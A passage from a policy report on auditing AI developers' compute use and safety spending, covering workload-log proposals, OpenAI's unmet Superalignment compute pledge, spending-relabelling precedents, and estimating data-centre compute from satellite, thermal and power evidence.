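An auditor who wants to rule out a violation has to assume the highest plausible utilisation, which for this company means accounting for about 94% of chip-hours each month. Larger companies would have to account for a greater share, since with a million chips, a gap of less than 1% would be enough to hide a violation. The required share also rises over time, because a company could spread a training run over several months and leave a smaller gap in each. California's and New York's threshold of 10^26 operations is easier to check. At 40% utilisation, a run that large would use almost all of this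 company's chips for a month, or leave a gap of 7 million chip-hours a month for ten months.

Hours may be missing because the logging software failed or because new chips arrived halfway through the month, so they don't prove that the company trained anything. The auditor can learn more by checking which chips the missing hours belong to. If every chip has a gap of about 2 hours and 20 minutes a day, a fault in the log is a likely explanation. If about 9,700 chips in one building have no entries all month, the auditor should ask what they were doing, because a large training run needs many chips working together.

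The 65 million hours in the log also need checking. Suppose the log records 5 million of them as idle. If the chips were actually busy, they could have performed another 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, and the total hours would still add up. The total would also be the same if a training job were labelled as customer service. Proving that a logged job ran requires other evidence, such as records signed by the hardware.

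The calculation also cannot detect chips that the company leaves out of its total. If the company has 110,000 chips but reports only 100,000 to the auditor, the calculation omits the 7.2 million chip-hours a month that the other 10,000 supply. The auditor could check the company's list of clusters against its chip purchases and cloud contracts, but would need outside measurements to find a site missing from all of these records.

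### Dean and Larsen's proposal for a public disclosure

Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026) proposes a log that would let outsiders check whether companies are slowing AI development. Dean and Larsen want developers to move compute from research that makes models more capable to other uses, especially serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter rule, under which companies could have to spend all their compute on inference during a temporary pause.

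Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would first record every workload in a database. They illustrate this with a few invented entries:

| Type of work | Chip | Chip-hours | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Nvidia GB200 | 96,000 | | train.py, web-mix-v9 |
| External inference | Google TPU v7 | 310 | m5 | 41 million tokens |
| External inference | Amazon Trainium2 | 0.4 | m5-mini | 52,000 tokens |
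| Internal inference | Nvidia H100 | 45 | m6-preview | 6.2 million tokens |
| Monitoring | Nvidia H100 | 8 | misuse-clf-3 | 41 million tokens |
| R&D | Nvidia GB200 | 12,400 | | evals.py, rl-envs-v2 |

External inference serves customers, internal inference serves the company's own staff and systems, and monitoring checks for misuse. Each entry also records when the job ran and who was responsible for it. Inference entries include a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one, and record whether the results feed into training. Without that last field, a company could freely produce training data under a rule that allows only inference.

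The extra fields make a false label easier to spot. In the last entry, the program's name, evals.py, suggests an evaluation, but the data's name suggests reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks that developers can use for training as well as for tests. An auditor who saw both names would have a reason to read the code.

The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 hours. The first job in the table takes 240,000 H100 hours if a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, but 288,000 if it counts as three. A company that does most of its research on GB200s could make research look smaller by choosing the lower rate, so Dean and Larsen would have the company publish its rates.

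Next, the company would use AI systems and staff to sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities, and estimate how much compute sat idle. Their example of the resulting disclosure looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
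| Idle | 7% |

Adding the 2% that feeds into training brings the capabilities share to 66%. In a second example, for a company that has agreed to slow down, the capabilities share falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

The company might publish such a disclosure every two weeks, along with its methods, an error estimate and any discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The sample would probably include a mislabelled project if such projects used 10% of the category's compute, but probably not if they used only 1%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description, and the sample would not include jobs logged as customer service.

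An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want false figures to have legal consequences. They suggest companies first include the disclosure in their SB 53 safety frameworks, which California can enforce with fines. Later it could become part of a company's financial reports or a separate legal duty. They expect chief executives and boards would check the figures more carefully if they risked making a false statement.

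They don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to evade it. A company might run work on computers outside the log or mislabel it, in some cases without its leaders knowing. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under such pressure. Nobody has yet tested this estimate on a company that was trying to cheat.

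Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports spending 20% on capabilities might be spending 26%. That is still far below 66%, so the public could tell that the company had slowed down. For the company with 100,000 chips, however, 6% is 4.3 million chip-hours a month. At 40% utilisation, two months of such errors could hide more than 10^25 FLOP. A log may therefore be precise enough to verify a change in how a company divides its compute, but too imprecise to rule out a single training run at the EU threshold.

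### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale has some of the same information in dollars. According to Tom's Hardware, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, which is at most 27% of that spending, compared with at most 44% a year earlier.

Anthropic doesn't break down the rest. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million, and that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion, or 66%. The 66% happens to match the capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's first example, but it would also include Anthropic's safety research and its employees' everyday use of Claude, and the prospectus gives no way to separate these from the training of new models.

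Even the 27% doesn't exactly match a category in the proposed log. Dean and Larsen would count free users as customers, which could raise Anthropic's share to about 34%. Shares of cost also differ from shares of chip-hours. Anthropic says it pays more per unit when it buys compute at short notice to meet demand. If it used this compute mainly to serve customers, they would account for a larger share of the cost than of the chip-hours.

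The dollar amounts in the prospectus are too coarse to answer a compute regulator's questions, though the prospectus was not meant to answer them. One percent of the half-year bill is about $90 million, enough for about six training runs at the EU threshold. Even a complete and accurate breakdown from Anthropic in whole percentages would not show whether a run of that size had taken place.

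## Safety spending and the problem of what counts as safety

Most safety spending leaves good records. An auditor can confirm a safety researcher's salary by matching the payroll to the bank statement. Those records are much weaker evidence of what she worked on, and even weaker evidence that her work made any AI system safer.

### Money, staff time and compute

Safety spending can be measured in money, as everything a firm charges to safety projects in a year, including wages, equipment, grants and the cost of chips. It can also be measured in staff time, as the hours people worked on those projects, or in compute, as the chip-hours the projects used, ideally converted to equivalent hours on one type of chip.

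The three measures can rank the same firms differently. The two invented firms below each spend $5 billion a year on research, $4 billion of it on compute and the rest on 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each.

| Spending on safety | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Compute | $80 million of $4 billion (2%) | $400 million of $4 billion (10%) |
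| Total money | $280 million of $5 billion (5.6%) | $450 million of $5 billion (9%) |

If Firm A truthfully advertises that one in five of its researchers works on safety, and Firm B gives safety five times as much compute as Firm A does, neither is clearly more serious about safety. Some safety research is theoretical and needs few chips, but a large team without compute can't run experiments on large models.

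A safety percentage also depends on the total the firm divides by. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes 6% to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring. In the EconoTimes account, the 12% is the share of research compute used for AI-driven research, so Scripps News probably merged two figures. If research takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, which is roughly research's share of the costs in the company's prospectus, the 6% is about 4% of the company's total compute.

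The estimate covers about a week, and Anthropic made it itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

### A real cost with a doubtful label

A company that wants credit for safety spending has no reason to hide it, so an auditor can start from the company's list of safety projects and check each one against supporting records. Even if every salary, invoice and compute job on the list is genuine, the total can be far too high because many of the projects have little to do with safety. The main weakness of safety spending figures is therefore how the company decides which projects count as safety.

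Company records can overstate safety spending even when no one lies. A researcher may sincerely describe her work as safety research while her manager funds it because it improves the product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find the two very hard to separate because the company knows so much more about the work.

Records of total compute still need to be complete, because omissions can inflate the share reported as safety. Suppose a rule requires a firm to use 25% of its compute for safety, and the firm uses 20 units out of 100. If it leaves a rented cluster that supplies 20 units of non-safety compute out of its records, it can report 20 out of 80, or 25%. An auditor who checked only the safety projects would miss the omission.

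### Hard cases

Training a model to follow instructions is an early example of work that serves both safety and commercial purposes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used people's ratings to adjust GPT-3, an early language model. The adjusted models made fewer false statements and produced less toxic text. They were also much better products, since people preferred the answers of an adjusted model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Developers now train all their commercial chatbots to follow instructions, so a firm that counts this work as safety is including work it would have to do anyway to sell its product.

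Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for example to detect whether it is deceiving its users. Suppose a team discovers that a tenth of the model does almost nothing, and engineers use the finding to make the next training run cheaper. The team's work was real safety research, but it also helped the company build a stronger model sooner. An auditor who classified the project when it began would have had no reason to call it capabilities work.

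Filters that block requests for help with weapons or fraud clearly reduce risk, but their cost grows with the number of customers, so a company can double its spending on them by doubling its sales. The same applies to monitoring. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate of how much compute its new monitoring uses. If a company added 20 units of monitoring to every 100 units of other work, monitoring would take a sixth of its compute, and the company could come close to a 20% safety target without doing any safety research. If its engineers then halved the compute needed for the same monitoring, its safety spending would fall even though the protection stayed the same.

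Security staff protect models from theft by criminals and foreign governments, and the White House included this work in the safety commitments it obtained from AI companies in 2023. But the same staff also protect trade secrets and customer data, as they would at a bank.

A safety evaluation can double as a product test. If a developer spends $3 million testing how well its model finds flaws in software, the results show both how much the model might help hackers and how useful it might be to programmers. The developer could charge all $3 million to safety, split the cost in half, or charge only the extra amount that the safety questions added, perhaps $500,000. Each method is defensible, so an auditor would need the developer to choose one in advance and stick to it. A developer near the European compute threshold could gain from relabelling a training job as a safety evaluation, because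 this would raise its reported safety spending and lower its reported training compute.

### Testing for capabilities instead of safety

Dean and Larsen, whose workload log would sort all of a company's compute, avoid having to define safety. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also helps safety. The main examples are:

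- experiments to improve algorithms and data;
- generating or filtering data;
- training more capable AI systems;
- running models inside the company to support any of this.

Under this test, instruction training counts as capabilities work, and so does the interpretability project once engineers use its results. Taken literally, the test would leave very little that counts as non-capabilities research, because almost any study of a model may teach its developer something useful. Dean and Larsen relax it elsewhere by allowing non-capabilities research to have "minimal" effects on capabilities. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute classed as non-capabilities research.

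This approach suits a limit on capabilities research better than a minimum for safety work. A program that forecasts customer demand passes the test because it has no effect on what the model can do, but it isn't safety work.

A regulator could also ask whether the company would have paid for the work anyway, for commercial reasons. The table applies three possible tests to an invented company that spends $2 billion a year. In this example, the company approved the interpretability project for safety reasons, before anyone knew it would speed up training.

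| Activity | Cost | Reduces some risk | Has no capability benefit | Has no commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | $150 million | Counts | Counts | Excluded |
| Training to follow instructions | $120 million | Counts | Excluded | Excluded |
| Security staff | $60 million | Counts | Counts | Excluded |
| Interpretability research that also speeds up training | $40 million | Counts | Excluded | Counts |
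| Evaluation that the product team also uses to improve the model | $30 million | Counts | Excluded | Excluded |
| Research on detecting deception | $20 million | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Total | $420 million | $420 million (21%) | $230 million (11.5%) | $60 million (3%) |

The company could report 21% or 3% from the same accurate ledger. An auditor could apply the broadest test by reading project descriptions. Judging capability benefits requires engineers who understand the research, and they may have to revise their answers months later. The commercial test is the hardest to audit because it depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Budget memos written when managers approved the work are probably the best evidence of that.

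### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known pledge on safety spending shows how much such choices matter. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than humans, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

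Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

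One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. Suppose the chips it had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 million chip-hours a year. The source's examples of what the promise might have meant would then work out like this:

| Reading of the promise | First year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 million chip-hours | 80 million |
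| 5% every year | 5 million | 20 million |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 1 million | 20 million |

On the last reading, a team that received 1% in its first year had no grounds for complaint yet. Even on the most generous reading, the team's share of OpenAI's compute would have shrunk as the company grew, because the promise covered only compute it had already secured. If the company's total doubled every year, it would have 1.5 billion chip-hours over the four years, and the promised 80 million would be about 5% of that.

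In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement gives some support for this, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which is much narrower than "AI safety". If any safety work counts, OpenAI could include misuse filters and training models to follow instructions, and the six sources couldn't contradict it, because they knew only what their own team had received.

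An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked much of this. The contracts in force in July 2023 would have shown how much compute OpenAI had secured, and the quarterly budgets, refused requests and job logs would have shown how much the team got. But no log could have shown which reading OpenAI had intended or which other teams' jobs belonged in the total.

Outsiders learned about the shortfall from people rather than company records, and a regulator can't rely on employees to come forward whenever it needs information. Leike wrote on X after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never done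 so and would change the paperwork.

Public scorecards would not have revealed the problem. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including a general one to advance safety research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, deliberately excluding leaks and press reports such as Kahn's. OpenAI came first with 83%, against an average of 54%, but a company could earn the point for safety research by documenting any amount of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also uses companies' survey answers and grades their technical safety research, but none of its 37 indicators measures how much money or compute they spend on safety.

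Vague wording is common in companies' public claims. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims from 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. Ambiguous wording was one of the main reasons the others could not be directly verified. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company has met it. A compute pledge might specify a number of chip-hours per quarter, a list of eligible projects and a named log for calculating the total.

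### Proposals for a minimum share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety problems, such as making AI systems more honest and easier to interpret, and testing them for dangerous abilities. An auditor would need detailed rules to apply this target. If the invented company's $2 billion were all for research, its safety spending would be anywhere from less than a tenth of the target to nearly two-thirds of it, depending on which of the three tests in the earlier table the auditor used.

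The AI Futures Project proposes setting the safety minimum as a share of all the compute a company uses, not just its research compute. At least 70% would serve outside customers, at least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes or to outside safety nonprofits, and at most 5% would go to improving capabilities. Safety would therefore get 25 of the 30 percentage points that don't serve customers, or 83%. This makes the proposal far more demanding than a minimum of a third of the research budget, even though 25% is less than a third.

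In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer incentives to a fixed share. Under their proposal, if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies would keep more freedom, but someone would still have to decide which research was risky and which made automation safer before granting the incentive.

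A minimum share also leaves open who gives up the compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Only taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. In the baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research yields results. Committing to a share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. A company that labels capabilities research as safety could therefore make the downside much larger.

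### Enforcing the minimum by publishing the work

The AI Futures Project proposes a publication requirement so that auditors don't have to judge whether each project counts as safety research. A company could label any research as safety research, but it would have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on the compute set aside for safety. If it used that compute to improve its models, it would pay the full cost of work that also helped its competitors.

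Suppose a company could develop a better training method for $50 million and earn $80 million from it if rivals didn't have it. The company would gain $30 million by keeping the method secret. If publishing it let rivals copy it and reduced the earnings to $20 million, the company would lose $30 million, so it would do better to develop the method with other compute or not at all.

The auditor then mainly tests for completeness. She takes the list of jobs run on the safety allocation and traces each one to a published result. This is much closer to ordinary audit work than deciding whether an experiment was really about safety. Outside researchers can help by reading what the company publishes and pointing out obvious abuses.

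Publication removes the incentive to cheat only if competitors can use what they read. A published method would keep most of its value to the company if it worked only with the company's own chips or model design, or if the company were allowed to withhold crucial details.

The AI Futures Project concedes that publishing everything could make the safety research less useful. A company would avoid using its newest algorithms and production code in experiments, because rivals would see them, so its researchers might study systems unlike the ones that pose the danger. The proposal therefore allows exceptions, though each brings back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. Companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, with advance approval. Safety researchers could also ask outside auditors to approve further redactions in individual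 cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capabilities progress was still made public.

The minimum would start at about 5% to limit the damage from mistakes. At that level, the regulator could tolerate companies spending all of it on capabilities. The minimum would rise to 25% only once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research without too much capabilities progress. When the AI Futures Project models the full proposal, it still assumes that the published research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which would double the effective share for capabilities from 5% to 10%.

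The project also considers a version without publication to be competitive. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its best models. The regulator would adjust the minimum according to those gains. This version protects trade secrets, but auditors have to predict the value of research that the company understands better than they do.

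### Relabelling under other spending rules

Governments have long had rules that reward one kind of spending over another. Experience with these rules shows how far companies go in relabeling their spending, and which checks can catch it.

China has offered companies a lower tax rate if they spend enough on research. Under the 2008 rules, a company with sales above 200 million yuan had to spend at least 3% of its sales on research to qualify as a high-technology firm, which could cut its profit tax from 25% to 15%. A company with 1 billion yuan in sales, 100 million in profit and 28 million in research costs would be 2 million short. It could save about 10 million yuan in tax by spending another 2 million on research, or by moving 2 million from administration to research in its accounts.

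Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied tax records under this policy in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Unusually many companies reported research spending just above the threshold. Their other administrative costs dropped at the same point, which suggests that some had relabelled those costs as research. The study's model attributes 24.2% of reported research spending to relabelling. This estimate is based on patterns across many companies, so it can't be used to identify which of them cheated.

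An auditor could look for the same pattern at a single AI developer by checking whether another department's costs fell just as safety spending rose. If 40 engineers moved from "product quality" to "safety" in the month a rule took effect, she could compare their jobs before and after. She would need records from before the rule, and the check would miss work that the company had called safety from the start. The Chinese estimate may not apply to AI, but if about a quarter of a reported 25% safety share were relabelled, the real share would be about 19%.

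US health insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums (85% for large employers' plans) on medical care and quality improvement, and refund customers if they spend less. An auditor can check a medical claim against the hospital's or doctor's own copy of the bill, but spending on quality improvement often has no such outside record. The US Department of Health and Human Services reported in its 2022 rule for insurers, the *Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023*, that some insurers had counted office space, company parties and marketing as quality improvement. The rule limited the category to expenses directly related to quality improvement. AI developers would face a similar temptation to count a share of their rent and executives' salaries as safety spending.

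Insurers can also comply by spending more without achieving more. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that were below the minimum when it took effect with those already above it. Insurers below it increased their spending on medical claims almost one-for-one with their shortfall, by 7% in the market for individual customers, while premiums did not change. The spending was real and correctly labelled, but the rule had given insurers less reason to keep costs down. A safety minimum measured in chip-hours would have the same weakness, since a company could run its safety experiments inefficiently or repeat them needlessly. An auditor could compare the compute used with the results, but it can be hard to tell whether research was wasteful or thorough.

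US defence contractors provide the closest comparison for staff time. The government pays them by the hour under some contracts and a fixed price under others. A contractor that overruns a fixed-price job can recover the loss by recording the extra hours on a contract that pays by the hour. Finance staff can't detect this from the payroll, because the employee worked the hours and received the correct wage.

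The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits defense contracts for the Pentagon, carries out unannounced floor checks in which auditors ask employees what they are working on and compare the answers with their time records. These checks test whether employees are present and whether their hours are charged to the right contract, before anyone has much chance to coordinate answers. In 2018 Northrop Grumman agreed to pay $27.45 million to settle US government allegations that it had overstated the hours its employees worked on two Air Force contracts. That case was about how many hours were worked, and settlements of this kind can't show how often contractors charge genuine hours to the wrong contract.

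An auditor could do floor checks at an AI developer by choosing running jobs at random and asking the researchers responsible what each one is for. The auditor would learn more this way than by requesting a year's timesheets, since the researchers don't keep them. But AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, now do some of the work. According to Scripps News, about 30,000 of them do research and engineering at Anthropic at any given time. Dean and Larsen's log would record which agent started each research job and which further jobs and agents it launched. The auditor could follow that chain back to the employee who gave the first instruction and ask what she wanted to find out.

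## Measuring compute from outside the company

Floor checks and workload logs depend on what a company's staff say and record. Outsiders can also make independent measurements, using evidence the company does not supply. A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as a town, gives off heat and needs cooling equipment that is often visible from above. This approach suits compute much better than safety spending, because an office full of safety researchers looks like any other office from outside.

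### How road tests caught Volkswagen

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show in a laboratory test that the car's emissions stay below legal limits, and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University attached portable measuring equipment to the exhausts of two of these cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

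The road tests did not show what caused the difference. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but the regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new diesel models, the company admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and fully switched on the emission controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

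An auditor who compared Volkswagen's certificates with the laboratory readings would have found no error, because the readings were accurate. The researchers found the problem by measuring emissions in conditions the company had not prepared for. They could test cars that anyone could buy, but an AI developer doesn't have to let outsiders into its data centre, so most independent measurements of compute are made from much further away.

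### How much the company controls each source

No source is completely beyond a company's influence. The table ranks the main ones, starting with those the company controls least.

| Source | Who produces it | What the company can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Satellite operators, or anyone with an aircraft or drone | What is visible from above, for instance by putting cooling equipment indoors |
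| Chip makers' sales | Chip makers and resellers | Whose name is on the order |
| Grid connections and power bills | The electricity company | How much power it generates on site, which the bill leaves out |
| Cloud providers' billing | The provider | How it divides its work among providers and accounts |
| Building and air permits | A public authority, from the company's application | The plans and numbers in the application |

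Permits rank last because the company supplies most of the information in them. They can still be good evidence if the company had no reason to mislead anyone about compute when it applied. For example, a developer applying to install 40 backup generators is thinking about air-quality rules, and its application may reveal the size of the site years before a compute regulator asks.

Sales records and satellite images complement each other. If suppliers' records show that a developer received 120,000 chips but the developer lists only 100,000, an auditor knows to look for the other 20,000 but not where they are. A satellite image can show an unlisted building but not who owns the chips inside. Sales records can also be incomplete because chip makers sell many of their chips to server manufacturers and resellers, and may not know who ends up using them.

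### From a building's power to a number of chips

An outsider who knows how much power a data centre can draw can estimate how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation behind the organisation's public database of AI data centres. In simplified form, it has three steps:

1. Estimate the power of the whole facility.
2. Divide by the overhead for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. This gives the IT power, which is what the computing equipment uses.
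3. Divide by the IT power needed per chip.

The overhead in the second step is called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

IT power per chip is much higher than the power of the chip itself. An Nvidia H100 uses up to 700 watts, but the processors, memory and fans in its server also use power. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for IT equipment outside the servers, which brings the total to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip.

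The developer in the earlier example has 100,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips need 140 megawatts, and with an overhead factor of 1.2 the whole facility draws 168 megawatts. An outsider would work backwards from 168 megawatts, dividing by 1.2 to get 140 megawatts for the chips, then by 1.4 kilowatts per chip to get 100,000 chips.

If the estimate is accurate to within 15%, the outsider can say only that the site has between 85,000 and 115,000 chips. A 15% error in the developer's 72 million chip-hours a month is 10.8 million, more than the 7 million missing from its log. Even a perfect count would only confirm the 100,000 chips the developer has already declared, and would not show what they did in the missing hours.

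The same estimate is much more useful for finding an undeclared site. A data centre with 60,000 of these chips draws about 100 megawatts. Even with a 15% error, an outsider would estimate 85 to 115 megawatts at a location missing from the developer's list. A site with 10,000 chips draws only about 17 megawatts, which is easier to overlook. If the developer rented those chips inside a cloud provider's large building, an outsider could not use images to distinguish them from other customers' chips.

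### Epoch AI's estimates and their error

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Analysts look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling units with large fans. They use the type, number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and from that its IT power. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. This almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit.

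Most estimates are less precise, so an accuracy of 15% is optimistic for a single site that analysts have seen only from above. Analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the example developer, this means a range of about 71,000 to 140,000 chips, with a one in five chance that the true number is outside it. At the upper end, the error is 28.8 million chip-hours a month, four times the gap in the log.

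Comparisons with better evidence look more encouraging. Where Epoch AI could also estimate IT power another way, such as from the number of chips, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model partly to fit these cases, so errors may be larger at new sites. Misidentifying cooling equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

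Using several sources reduces this risk. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some of the estimates came from direct reports of the site's capacity and others from its cooling equipment or chips, so an error in one source was unlikely to affect all the others. Several sources could still depend on what the companies had said.

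Even with an accurate power figure, the type of chip remains uncertain. Epoch AI often has to infer the type from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. If the example's 140 megawatts of IT power supplied Nvidia GB200s instead of H100s, at about 2.1 kilowatts each, the site would have only 67,000 chips. But if each did the work of 2.5 H100s, the site would have as much compute as 168,000 H100s, two-thirds more than the outsider had estimated.

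Analysts can also disagree about the same sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that in Epoch AI's data, the Amazon campus built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders can't easily find out why, because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI publishes its method, but not detailed instructions for interpreting the satellite images.

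Coverage is the most important figure for a regulator worried about hidden sites. Epoch AI compares the compute at its listed sites with its estimate of all AI chips sold, and calculates that the list included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). The rest may not be hidden, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, covers the United States better than other countries, and misses many data centres below 100 megawatts. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. A developer's undeclared cluster could be in any of these groups, so its absence from the list is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

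The list also often can't show who uses the compute at a site. Developers rent compute from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret, and several customers may share a building. A regulator who adds up the chips at a developer's known sites may count some that someone else uses.

### The turbines in Memphis

Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, which an ordinary photograph can't. This mattered in 2025 at Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid connection was not ready, so xAI brought in gas turbines to generate power. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators* (2025) reports that a 150-megawatt substation for the site should have been finished by the end of 2024.

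An environmental group obtained aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis data center, more than the company had included in its permit applications, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. Memphis mayor Paul Young then said he had been in contact with xAI and that only 15 turbines were on and the others were stored at the site. The Guardian's *Elon Musk's xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer* (2025) reports that thermal images from the group showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat.

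The mayor and the environmental group agreed that there were 35 turbines, so an ordinary photograph could not have settled whether 20 of them were in storage. The thermal images are strong evidence against that claim, but they record only one moment, and a hot turbine may be running at low power. The public heard the claim from the mayor, and xAI did not answer The Guardian's questions, so it isn't clear exactly what the company had told him. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

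A similar dispute followed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second data centre. In early 2026 reporters flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found 15 turbines running without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Public records showed 18 of the 27 turbines there had been in use since November. This time the dispute was mainly over whether the law required permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator said it didn't, because the turbines were on trailers and therefore mobile. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected this argument and allowed a lawsuit against xAI to continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

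The images were meant to show pollution, but a regulator could use the same method to estimate compute. The lawsuit alleges that the 27 turbines have a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. At 1.68 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the turbines could supply about 295,000 chips like those in the example. If only 15 were running, they could supply about 164,000. Someone who counted turbines without checking which were hot could therefore overestimate the compute in use by 80%.

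### What electricity companies can measure

An electricity company's meter is far more precise than an estimate from the air. Meters for large customers are typically accurate to within about half a percent, and the company being audited has no part in reading them. However, they don't measure power that the data centre generates itself. In Memphis, an auditor who relied on the grid's meters alone would have missed all the power the turbines supplied.

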